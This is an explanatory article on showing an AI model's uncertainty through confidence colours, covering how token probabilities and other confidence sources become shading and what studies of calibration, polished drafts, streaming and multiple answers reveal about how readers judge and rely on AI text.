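# Showing an AI model's uncertainty in its text: confidence colours and the finished look of generated writing

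## How a model's confidence becomes a colour on the page

Confidence shading uses background colour to show an estimate of how reliable each part of an AI-generated text is. Text with a high estimate usually stays plain, while a doubtful name or date might appear on yellow or red. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, normally produce text in which a guess looks the same as a well-supported fact, so readers can't see which one to check. Researchers have tested confidence shading on readers, with mixed results. Whether it helps depends on how good the estimates are and what readers do when they see the colours.

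A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software draws one of them. *LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) gives an example from a tool for reading AI text closely. In reply to a prompt about a lecture by the novelist Italo Calvino, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a sentence containing the phrase "particularly concerning themes". The model had given "concerning" a probability of 11.76%. Three other tokens were more probable: "the" at 15.11%, "through" at 13.91% and "in" at 12.80%. About a third of the probability lay outside the top five candidates. At the same position in its own reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote "and" with a probability of 49.27%, but a full stop had 37.19%, so the sentence could easily have ended there.

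A chat window prints the drawn token without its probability or those of the alternatives, so "concerning" looks as settled as a word with a probability of 99%. Berry considers this the central oddity of generated text, which is one of many nearly equivalent draws but reads as a finished sentence. In *LLM-FACETS*, a framework for auditing language models, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) knew of no standard web interface that shows token probabilities in a form non-technical users can read.

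### From probability to colour

Developers usually receive token probabilities as logprobs, which are their natural logarithms. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and lower probabilities have more negative logprobs, such as −0.69 for 0.5 and −2.30 for 0.1.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe a typical conversion, which they used in an experiment with medical questions. They first drop punctuation and formatting symbols. They then average the logprobs of the tokens that make up each word, and turn the average into an uncertainty score:

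uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean logprob)

Each word gets a red background, darker for higher uncertainty. Readers can hover over a word for its exact value, and they can set a threshold so that only words above it stand out.

A model might split the word "uncertainty" into "un", "certain" and "ty", with logprobs of, say, −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9.

| Piece of text | Logprob | Probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
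| un | −0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| certain | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.393 |
| ty | −0.9 | 0.407 | 0.593 |
| Whole word, by averaging | −0.5 | 0.607 | 0.393 |

The display highlights the word when the threshold is 0.3 but leaves it plain at 0.4 or 0.5. Berry's tool leaves tokens above roughly 70% probability (an uncertainty of 0.3) uncoloured and shades the rest from pale yellow through orange to deep red. It colours tokens rather than whole words, so it would leave "un" plain and give "ty" a deeper colour than "certain".

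Averaging can mask one uncertain part of a word when the other two are confident. Here "ty" alone would cross a threshold of 0.5, but the word as a whole does not. A designer could instead multiply the three probabilities, which gives the chance of drawing all three parts in a row. That chance is 0.223, so the uncertainty would be 0.777 and the word would be dark red. But a product shrinks with every extra token, so long words would look doubtful just because they are long. Averaging avoids this. Either choice is defensible, but the reader sees only the colour, not the method behind it. The mathematics also gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.3 to one of 0.5.

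### Four sources of a confidence value

Token probabilities are only one source for the number behind a colour. Villavicencio and colleagues sort the methods into three families: token probabilities, the model's own statement of confidence, and agreement among repeated answers. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report better confidence, lists the same three. A fourth method compares the text with outside sources. These methods measure different things, but any of them can be used to colour a single word or a whole answer. The choice between colouring words and colouring whole answers also changes how readers behave.

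Token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them to generate text, and they can be tied to an exact word. But they measure how likely the wording is, so a low value may reflect either a doubtful date or a free choice among synonyms. A false statement can also get a high value if the model has learned to produce it fluently.

To get stated confidence, a developer asks the model for a percentage or for a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The value refers to the claim rather than its wording, and the method works with any model that can answer a question. However, the model generates the percentage as text, and it may not match the answer's chance of being right. In a hybrid method called P(True), the developer asks the model whether an answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "true".

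The agreement method puts the same question to the model several times. If nine answers out of ten give the same year, the confidence is 0.9. The method has to compare the meaning of the answers, because their wording varies a great deal from run to run. When Berry sent one prompt to Gemini 2.0 Flash five times, pairs of replies shared on average only 42.4% of their words. The method catches details that the model makes up afresh each time, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats every time. It also multiplies the computation needed.

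A factuality score estimates whether a statement is true or supported by comparing it with outside sources. In the version that Lucas and colleagues describe, the software splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against documents it has retrieved. Only this method uses information from outside the model, so it can catch an error that is fluent, confident and consistent. But if the documents contain the same error, the check will miss it, and if they are off the subject, a true claim will look unsupported. Lucas and colleagues therefore report the relevance of the documents as a separate score. They also warn that a second language model used as the judge has its own biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

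### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 90%, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of those are right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group, so it is overconfident there by ten points. Its accuracy is 60% in the second, so it is perfectly calibrated there. The usual summary figure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, and is zero when calibration is perfect. Here it is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

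A useful display needs more than a low ECE. If the same model had given all 100 answers a confidence of 72%, its ECE would be zero, because 72 of them are right, but every answer would have the same colour. The confidence values must also separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, another common measure, reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so a wrong answer at 90% scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01.

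Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Post-training tends to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, before and after post-training. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and took each model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. Post-training together with the chat format raised accuracy by almost five points on average, but it also worsened calibration, raising the average ECE from about 0.06 to 0.22. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the larger Llama 3.1 model, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in the smaller Gemma 3.

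The post-trained models still did worse than the base models when asked for their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found what they call an ownership bias. Models gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own reply than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message, by 16 to 27 points on average depending on how the researchers asked. An easy correction may be to show the model its answer as if the user had written it, then ask for a confidence value. These results come from multiple-choice questions and mid-sized models, so the exact figures may not carry over to free text from the largest systems.

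*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect the pattern. It argues that ordinary pre-training, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the token that really came next, can make the model calibrated over the meanings of its answers as well as over single tokens. The argument does not extend to models post-trained with reinforcement learning or models that write out a chain of reasoning first, though these could still be well calibrated.

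Some commercial models are well calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 at its standard setting had an ECE of 0.067, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.086. A human tester had the lowest error. The spread between models was large, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.141 and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.344. Calibration was worse on harder material. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found no well-calibrated model on its proof tasks, and the best three, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average errors of 0.12 to 0.13. For shading, errors at the top of the confidence scale matter most, because a display leaves that text plain. In that range, GPT-5.2 was off by only 0.008 and Gemini 3.1 by 0.12.

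*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit of question answering published in September 2026, reports a less comfortable result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. In one condition, the model gave 123 answers with a stated confidence between 90 and 100. Their average confidence was 98.5, but 82.9% of them were right. About 21 wrong answers therefore had practically the same confidence as the 102 right ones, and a threshold below 90 would highlight none of those errors. In a second condition, five answers fell below 90, and only one of them was right. Low values were therefore informative but rare, and about 22 other errors stayed in the 90–100 range. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence values more widely.

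These tests use different questions, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A designer therefore cannot assume that good calibration on one kind of question will hold on another. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better calibration across 16 benchmarks after training open-weight models to use a wider range of confidence values. For now, a display built on stated confidence will leave many errors unmarked, even with a strong model.

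### Who still returns token probabilities

Shading by token probability requires a provider that returns the probabilities, and the most capable commercial models now mostly do not return them. In July 2025, for example, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs (log probabilities) for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform, with the chosen token shown beside its top alternatives. Google dropped the feature in the next generation of models. In the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests which had worked until then had begun to fail. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a bug or a decision. The reply on Google's forum was that the system was working as intended and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from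 the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Whether OpenAI's models return logprobs depends on reasoning, the intermediate text that a model generates before its reply. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says to remove any request for logprobs unless the reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also states that Astra does not support logprobs. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with reasoning off, so token shading should remain possible with them. Even a permitted request may fail. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that they could get the chosen token's logprob from GPT-5.2 but got server errors when they asked for two or more alternatives.

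Anthropic offers an interface that lets code written for OpenAI's models call Claude instead. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists both logprob fields as "Ignored". Berry also found no token probabilities in Claude's public interface. By contrast, the documentation for Spring, a software framework, includes logprobs among the settings for the Chinese company DeepSeek's chat interface. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities directly, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did.

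A designer who wants token-level colours must therefore use an open-weight model, an older commercial one, or a current one with its reasoning switched off. Logprobs from a reasoning model may not help much anyway. *CALIBER* points out that the probability that matters for such a model is that of its multi-step solution being correct. Once the intermediate text has reached an answer, the model may give that answer's tokens a probability close to 1, even if the steps were unsound.

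### Reliance and trust

Experiments on confidence shading have to measure what readers do with the text, and three rates describe this. Overreliance is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person accepts. Underreliance is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Appropriate reliance is the share of all decisions in which the person accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one.

Suppose an AI system gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reader accepts 72 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Overreliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Underreliance, the share of right answers rejected, is 8 out of 80, or 10%. The reader decided correctly 77 times in 100, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting 5 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have an overreliance of 100% but would decide correctly 80 times in 100, so the overall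 share of correct decisions can make blind acceptance look good when the system is usually right.

The opposite problem arises when a display makes people wary of everything. If red shading led the first reader to reject ten more wrong answers but also twenty more right ones, overreliance would drop from 75% to 25%, but underreliance would rise to 35%. The reader would decide correctly only 67 times in 100, yet the display would look like a success in a study that measured only overreliance.

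Many experiments report agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. Agreement includes accepting both correct and incorrect answers, so it means little unless we know how often the AI was right. Villavicencio and colleagues fixed that rate in advance by showing each participant four correct and four incorrect answers.

Self-reported trust comes from a questionnaire, typically given after the task, and measures people's opinion of a system rather than how they use its answers. A person may rate a system as untrustworthy and still accept its wrong answers, because checking takes time or they have no better answer. Someone else may rate it highly because its uncertainty is visible, which also helps them reject more of its errors. A fall in trust ratings after a designer adds colour is therefore not evidence that people accept fewer mistakes. To measure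 that, experimenters have to count the wrong answers people accept.

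## A polished proposal and the label "Early Draft"

Confidence shading is a remedy for text that looks more reliable than it is, so it matters how much harm the finished look does on its own. Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, published an experiment on this. Its research group, the Teamwork Lab, asked 903 knowledge workers to review a colleague's draft proposal containing two deliberate flaws.

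The proposal was meant to reduce the number of support requests, or "tickets", that employees send to an IT department. It included a self-help hub but no strategy for directing employees to it. It also measured success by visits to the website, even though the aim was fewer tickets.

The researchers randomly gave each reviewer one of three versions. The first was unpolished. The second had been polished by an AI tool. Atlassian defines polishing as fixing the grammar, adding formatting and replacing plain words with business language. The third was the polished text with the line "Status: Early Draft" and an explicit request for feedback. The researchers counted how many reviewers noticed the flaws and measured perceived finality, which is how much a reader sees a text as complete and no longer open to change.

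| Measure | Polished version | Polished version with label |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the missing adoption strategy | 22% less likely than with the unpolished version | No figure |
| Noticing the wrong measure of success | 15% less likely | No figure |
| Willingness to give feedback | 18% lower | Back to the unpolished level |
| Rating the draft as highly finalised | 2.5 times as likely (37% of reviewers) | 21% of reviewers |
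| Rating the author's effort as high | 1.7 times as likely (64%) | 69% |

The percentages for the two flaws are relative, and Atlassian doesn't give the rates behind them. If half the reviewers of the unpolished version noticed the missing strategy, about 39% noticed it in the polished one, a difference of 11 percentage points. If only a fifth noticed it in the unpolished version, about 16% noticed it in the polished one, a difference of about 4 points.

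Without those rates, it is also hard to judge how much of the result could be due to chance. Atlassian calls the fall in flaw detection significant but gives no margins of error. With about 300 people in each group and an assumed starting rate of 50%, a gap has to reach about eight percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A 22% fall (11 points) would be significant, but a 15% fall (7.5 points) would fall just short.

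### How much the label restores

Atlassian concludes that the label "almost entirely negates" the effect of polish. The published figures support this for the reviewers' attitudes. Their willingness to criticise returned to the unpolished level, and the share who rated the draft as highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%. How close 21% is to the unpolished level depends on whether "2.5 times" is a ratio of shares or a ratio of odds, which statistical reports often use. If it is a ratio of shares, about 15% of reviewers gave the unpolished draft that rating, and the label removed 16 of the 22 points that polish had added. If it is a ratio of odds, the odds at 37% are 0.37/0.63, or 0.59, and dividing by 2.5 gives 0.23, or a share of 19%, so the label removed 16 of 18 points.

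The label clearly changed what people thought of the text, but we don't know whether it helped them find more of the flaws, because Atlassian gives no detection figures for the labelled version. A reviewer may regard a draft as unfinished, be glad to criticise it and still not notice that it lacks an adoption strategy. Trust ratings and reliance can differ in much the same way.

The label also came with a request for feedback, which probably makes people more willing to criticise a draft, even one not labelled early. Separating the two effects would take another group of reviewers who saw the request without the label. A language model coded all the open-ended answers, and Atlassian reports no check of its coding against human judges. The detection rates are probably based on those answers and, if so, depend on how the model coded vague remarks that only hinted at a flaw.

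The experiment tested AI as a copy editor. The polished version represents a person's rough notes after an AI tool has tidied them, and the researchers planted the flaws themselves. Confidence shading is designed to expose other kinds of mistakes, such as the invented dates a chatbot can produce when it writes an answer from scratch. Shading would have done little to expose this proposal's flaws, because a missing strategy has no words to colour, and a language model would probably assign a high probability to "website traffic" as a common measure of success. A label on the whole document at least covers omissions, although it doesn't help the reader find them.

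Polish sharply reduced detection among reviewers under 30 and entry-level staff, but hardly changed it among managers or people aged 46 and over. Atlassian attributes this to experience, which is plausible. Managers tend to be older, though, so the differences by age and seniority may reflect the same effect. The subgroups are also smaller than the full sample, so a modest effect is easier to miss.

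Experience made a similar difference in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025). Hazra, Majumder and colleagues paid people with a background in computer science to edit the abstracts of research papers, with a bonus if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen abstract of theirs. Some editors received the original abstract and others a version by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Editors who didn't know the source changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the originals, but those with doctorates edited the AI abstracts more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that less experienced editors took smooth writing for high quality.

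The lighter editing may have been justified in this case. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the human ones, a difference well within chance. Telling editors that an AI had written the abstract apparently did not make them scrutinize it more closely. They changed 211 characters on average when told, compared with 245 when they didn't know.

### Rough edges as a sign that a text can change

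The Teamwork Lab began with the idea that readers unconsciously take misspellings and abbreviations as a sign that a draft needs careful review. The sign made sense as long as polishing took work. An author who had spent hours on the wording had presumably settled the content first, and asking for a new plan meant asking the author to discard that work. Rough notes took less work to change, so criticism was easier for both author and reader.

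With AI, polished writing no longer shows that someone worked hard on it. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a paper on research done with AI agents, observes that a hastily conceived study can now read as confidently as a real contribution, so reviewers lose a clue to how much effort went into it. Gureckis's blog post *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* draws a comparison with papers from the typewriter era, when keeping a sentence could mean retyping a page. Readers do not seem to have adjusted. Atlassian's reviewers were still much more likely to credit the author of the polished draft with high effort, although a tool can do such polishing in seconds.

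Architects have long deliberately used the difference between rough and finished drawings. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) gave a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 returned it. The questionnaire showed one design as an exact line plot, a shaded image and a computer-generated pencil sketch. All three came from the same geometric model, so only the drawing style differed.

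Among the respondents who regularly used design software, 53% would show a client the sketch as a first draft, 33% the line plot and 22% the shaded image (some chose more than one). Only 8% chose the sketch for a final presentation. Those who preferred it for early drafts said it showed that the design was preliminary and kept attention away from undecided details. Respondents were also more willing to draw their changes directly on the sketch than on the shaded image (69% versus 33%).

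The percentages describe about 36 people, so the 8% is three of them. These professionals said what they would do, but they didn't have to find a mistake in the building. The study therefore supports the idea that a rough look invites changes, but it doesn't show that people notice more errors in a sketch. Respondents found the line plot clearer and easier to understand. Schumann and colleagues suggest that a sketch draws viewers in because they have to fill its gaps from their own experience.

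In *We walk the line*, McGrath, Bresciani and Eppler (2016) observed 37 pairs of managers developing ideas on a shared digital whiteboard, instead of asking them about their intentions. Icons with sketchy lines, which looked less finished, led the pairs to elaborate more on the ideas in their discussion. But a rough look doesn't always have this effect. In an earlier experiment with typefaces, McGrath (2015) expected people to comment more freely on their collaboration when the letters looked unfinished, but they commented more with the finished-looking typeface, apparently because it was familiar.

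A rough look probably works best when readers already know what it means. Most people have seen pencil sketches and understand that the design can still change. Readers haven't learned what a pale yellow word in a chatbot's answer means, so some may take the colour for emphasis.

### Ease of reading and judged truth

Polish might also affect readers through processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. If people treat ease as a sign of truth, they will accept more errors in text that reads smoothly, whether or not they think it is final.

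*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999) tested this with 229 students, who judged statements of the form "City A is in Country B". They judged statements true more often when the text was blue or red, which stood out on the white screen, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) found no effect of colour contrast on judged truth in two online studies, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which showed that the contrast had made reading easier. The researchers' meta-analysis of these and earlier results suggested that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought.

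This is mildly encouraging for confidence shading. A coloured background changes the contrast of the words on it, so if contrast strongly affected belief, shading would make readers doubt or believe a passage regardless of what the colour was meant to show.

Repetition can also make a statement fluent, and people rate repeated statements as truer than new ones. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people learn from experience that what is easy to process tends to be true. In one of its three experiments, training that changed the relation between ease and truth reversed the effect. If people do learn this cue, readers who meet a lot of fluent but false AI text could come to distrust fluency. The managers in Atlassian's sample may already have read enough well-written bad proposals to distrust it, but this is only a guess.

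Ease of reading is a poor explanation of Atlassian's result, because the polished proposal was harder to read. Reviewers noticed less in it even though they spent 62% more time on it and read it 31% more slowly, so they were evidently not skimming. Reading 31% more slowly adds only about 45% to the time for the same text, so the polished version was probably also longer, unless reviewers spent the remaining time writing comments. Length may have had its own effect, since longer AI answers can raise readers' confidence. Ease of reading also fits the planted flaws poorly, because they were an omission and a poor choice of measure rather than false statements that a reader could mistake for true ones.

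That leaves two explanations. Reviewers may have taken the polished draft for a finished one and stopped looking for basic problems, as the Teamwork Lab supposes. Or the business language may have hidden the flaws by using up reviewers' attention. Gureckis similarly complains that research papers written by people and then polished by AI contain good work, but that exhaustive analyses and too many figures make it hard to understand.

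The missing detection figures for the labelled draft could help to show whether reviewers overlook flaws because a polished text seems finished or because its prose is dense. A label changes what readers believe about the status of a text but doesn't change the prose. If reviewers of the labelled draft found the flaws as often as reviewers of the unpolished one, perceived finality would be the better explanation. If they still missed them, the wording would be the more likely cause, and a label could do little to help.

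### A full answer or an outline

The pattern also appears in everyday use of AI, in a weaker form. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), a study of people's skill in working with AI, covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. Users gave more direction in these conversations but checked the result less. They were more likely than users in the other conversations to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), and less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1).

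Noticing missing context is the everyday equivalent of noticing the missing adoption strategy, and it drops the most. The comparison is only correlational, though, and Anthropic itself offers innocent explanations. People who ask for a page layout may have few facts to check, and people who ask for code may test it by running it, which doesn't appear in the chat.

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Welzel and Vincent examined what people take from an AI text when they write their own. Their 47 participants read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. One task was to analyse a character's decision, and the suggestion, when given, was a complete answer in finished prose. The other was a creative task, rewriting the last scene from another character's point of view, for which the suggestion was an outline of five points with a suggested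 focus.

Welzel and Vincent then scored how closely each response matched the suggestion. One measure, word overlap, is the number of different words the two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. People who never saw the suggestion still used some of its words because they were writing about the same story, so their score served as the baseline. The full answer raised word overlap from 0.104 to 0.128, and also raised the similarity in structure and sentiment. With the outline, word overlap went from 0.082 to 0.087, which could easily be chance, and only the match in sentiment rose significantly.

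The study can't show that finished prose influences what people write more than an outline does, because format and task varied together. Everyone who got a full answer was writing an analysis and everyone who got an outline was writing fiction, a problem Welzel and Vincent acknowledge. The scoring is also a problem, since a page of fiction can follow a five-point plan faithfully and share few words with it. The participants' own accounts suggest the opposite effect, as 22 people who received the outline said they had used it, compared with only 15 who received the full answer, although the two groups were almost equal in size.

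The study shows that people who read a finished answer write somewhat more like it, even when they don't copy. Despite its title, it doesn't measure overreliance either. The researchers had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so participants had no planted errors to accept or reject.

Welzel and Vincent suggest from this that changing the form of the help may do more than adding warnings to it. Some designers already work this way. In *Confusing artifact quality with certainty*, Gothelf advises product teams to ask AI tools for greyscale prototypes, so that customers and managers respond to the idea instead of the finish, though he offers no data for this. Chat interfaces that display text as if someone were typing it also make it look unfinished, but only until the animation stops. Although Atlassian is confident in the label, it advises people who want meaningful feedback to consider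 sending the unpolished version, which is also quicker for colleagues to read.

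## Text that appears as if someone were typing it

Most chatbots display an answer a few words at a time, so for several seconds it looks like a message that somebody is still typing. Developers call this streaming. The best evidence so far suggests that people think better of an answer when they have watched it appear, although one might expect them to judge it more critically because it briefly looks unfinished.

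### Why chat products stream their answers

The technical reason for streaming is that users can start reading earlier, because the model generates its answer one token at a time. Suppose a model needs two seconds for its first token and then produces 25 tokens a second. A 500-token answer takes 22 seconds to complete. Without streaming, the user sees nothing until the answer is complete, but with streaming they can start reading after two seconds. They probably won't have to wait again, since good adult readers manage 200 to 400 words a minute (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025, *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*), which is roughly 4 to 9 tokens a second.

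Streaming therefore reflects how the model works. The signs of a human author are separate, and a designer could remove them without delaying the answer. Many tools show a blinking cursor, for example, although nobody is typing. The three dots before a reply come from messaging apps, where they mean that another person is typing. A spinning wheel would suggest instead that software is busy. Earlier research cited in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that a typing indicator gave novice users a stronger feeling of social presence. *Beyond Words* (2025) studies chat agents that pause and correct themselves as they "type".

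Chatbots also usually refer to themselves as "I". In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on 1,530 adults in the United States, using a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". Its replies came as text alone or as text with speech. The pronoun had no consistent effect across the sample. Adding speech made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, so a voice may matter more than the pronoun.

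### Five ways for the same text to appear

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the way a text appears changes what people think of it. They asked 297 people to imagine they were writers in ten scenarios, five creative (such as a story for young adults) and five professional (such as material for a tourist agency). In each scenario, participants read a prepared opening, pressed a button and watched an AI continuation appear in red. The researchers had prepared all the continuations with GPT-4 and paired them with display styles at random, so no style should have had better text than another.

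The slow style ran at 160 words a minute, a little faster than people type. The medium style ran at 600, slightly faster than average reading speed. The fast style ran at 6,000, which would print a 100-word paragraph in one second. The other two styles also ran at 600 words a minute but were deliberately unlike human typing. One started from the last character and worked backwards, and the other inserted characters in random order.

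Participants rated each continuation on five-point scales, which the researchers coded from −2 to 2. The last column below gives the effect size as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that display style explains after setting aside the share explained by genre. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Average rating | Slow | Medium | Fast | Backwards | Random | Effect size |
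|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 | 0.19 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Seems human | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Trustworthy | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Would use the tool | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Participants found medium speed the most comfortable and rated its text highest for quality. The researchers had predicted no difference in quality because the texts were the same. Slow and medium text seemed more human than fast text. Participants trusted the backwards and random styles less than the other three.

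Much of the effect in each row comes from the backwards and random styles, which ordinary chat products don't use. Medium and fast differ in quality by only 0.14 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the three forward speeds did not differ significantly in trust. A developer who slowed a chatbot to just above reading speed could therefore expect more comfortable readers, but not much more trust.

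Zhou and colleagues compared three speeds of forward typing and found no evidence that speed affected participants' willingness to adopt the tool. They had expected people to prefer fast text for professional writing and slower text for creative writing, and neither preference appeared. But participants were clearly less willing to use a tool that wrote backwards or at random.

In their comments, participants credited the text with qualities that came from how it was displayed. One wrote that slow text gives "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which leads people to assume the answer is accurate. Another wrote that the random style had "a lot more creativity", although every style displayed the same set of texts.

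However, the participants only imagined being the writers. They hadn't written the opening, couldn't edit it, and never had to decide whether to keep the continuation. The researchers also didn't plant any errors, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a typing effect makes people accept more mistakes.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses a much larger dataset, which records real choices people made on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. Visitors enter a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and visitors can vote for the better answer. From March 2026, to save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer when a model had already answered the same prompt. It chose at random between the stored answer and a fresh one.

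The site's programmers wanted stored answers to look streamed too, so their code split the text into about fifteen pieces and added short pauses. But a server fault shortened the pauses. The typical stored answer filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a fresh one took 4.3 seconds.

This accident sharply lowered the stored answers' share of votes. Chen and colleagues had votes on 265 texts that were shown both ways, streamed and all at once, with identical wording. Excluding ties, these texts won 57% of their votes when streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters could also attach labels to explain their choice. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

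Stored answers received fewer thumbs-up partly because of the contrast with a neighbouring answer that was still growing. But they also received fewer when both sides appeared at once, so contrast can't be the whole explanation. Visitors may have taken visible writing as a sign of effort, or they may have read a growing text more carefully than one that arrived whole. Chen and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

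The effect is surprisingly large compared with the one in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where the fast text appeared almost instantly and did only slightly worse. The results probably differ because the tasks did. A person who rates one text at a time may give both versions nearly the same score, while a vote between two answers can turn a slight preference into a win or a loss.

Voters called an answer less complete when it appeared all at once, even though it then looked finished from the start. This doesn't fit well with the idea that an unfinished look invites criticism. Both versions showed the same stored text, including any errors, so the display changed only how correct the answer seemed. Nobody compared the votes with the truth, so it's unclear which display led to better judgments. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026), in which people accepted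 AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line. The difference was smaller when people needed to understand the content.

In 324,029 other conversations on the site, streamed answers that took longer than usual for their length did not win detectably more often. A pause before the first word may have a different effect. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with GPT-4o and delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The text then always streamed at the same rate. Participants rated the replies less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11). Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

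The delay had no significant effect on trust in the information, and people sent as many prompts and copied as much text. Still, a company could add a pause to make its product seem more thoughtful, and users have no way to check how long the model needed. Tan and colleagues discuss such artificial pauses as a deceptive design pattern and recommend telling users about them or letting users control them.

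### One answer out of many

A chatbot also resembles a person in giving one reply to each question, although the software could run the model ten times and show all ten answers. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman describe how Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case he collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common. Nielsen and colleagues argue that chat interfaces make such comparisons difficult, and that even a random answer can anchor a judge's thinking.

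Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tested whether seeing how a model's answers vary changes how people regard it. Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, worked on one of four questions using three displays: a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with similar sentences in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed.

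The display had no statistically significant effect on any of these. With 19 people, the study could have detected only a large effect, and participants may not have read all ten answers closely. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that a single response fosters undue trust, a hypothesis that the questionnaires did not confirm.

The interviews partly support this. Six of the 19 participants said one answer wasn't enough to judge the model's reliability. One had been inclined to trust a single answer, but concluded after seeing several conflicting ones that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Others took the variation as a sign of wide knowledge, or found it more human because a person also answers differently each time. One participant said they wouldn't even check Google when the ten answers agreed.

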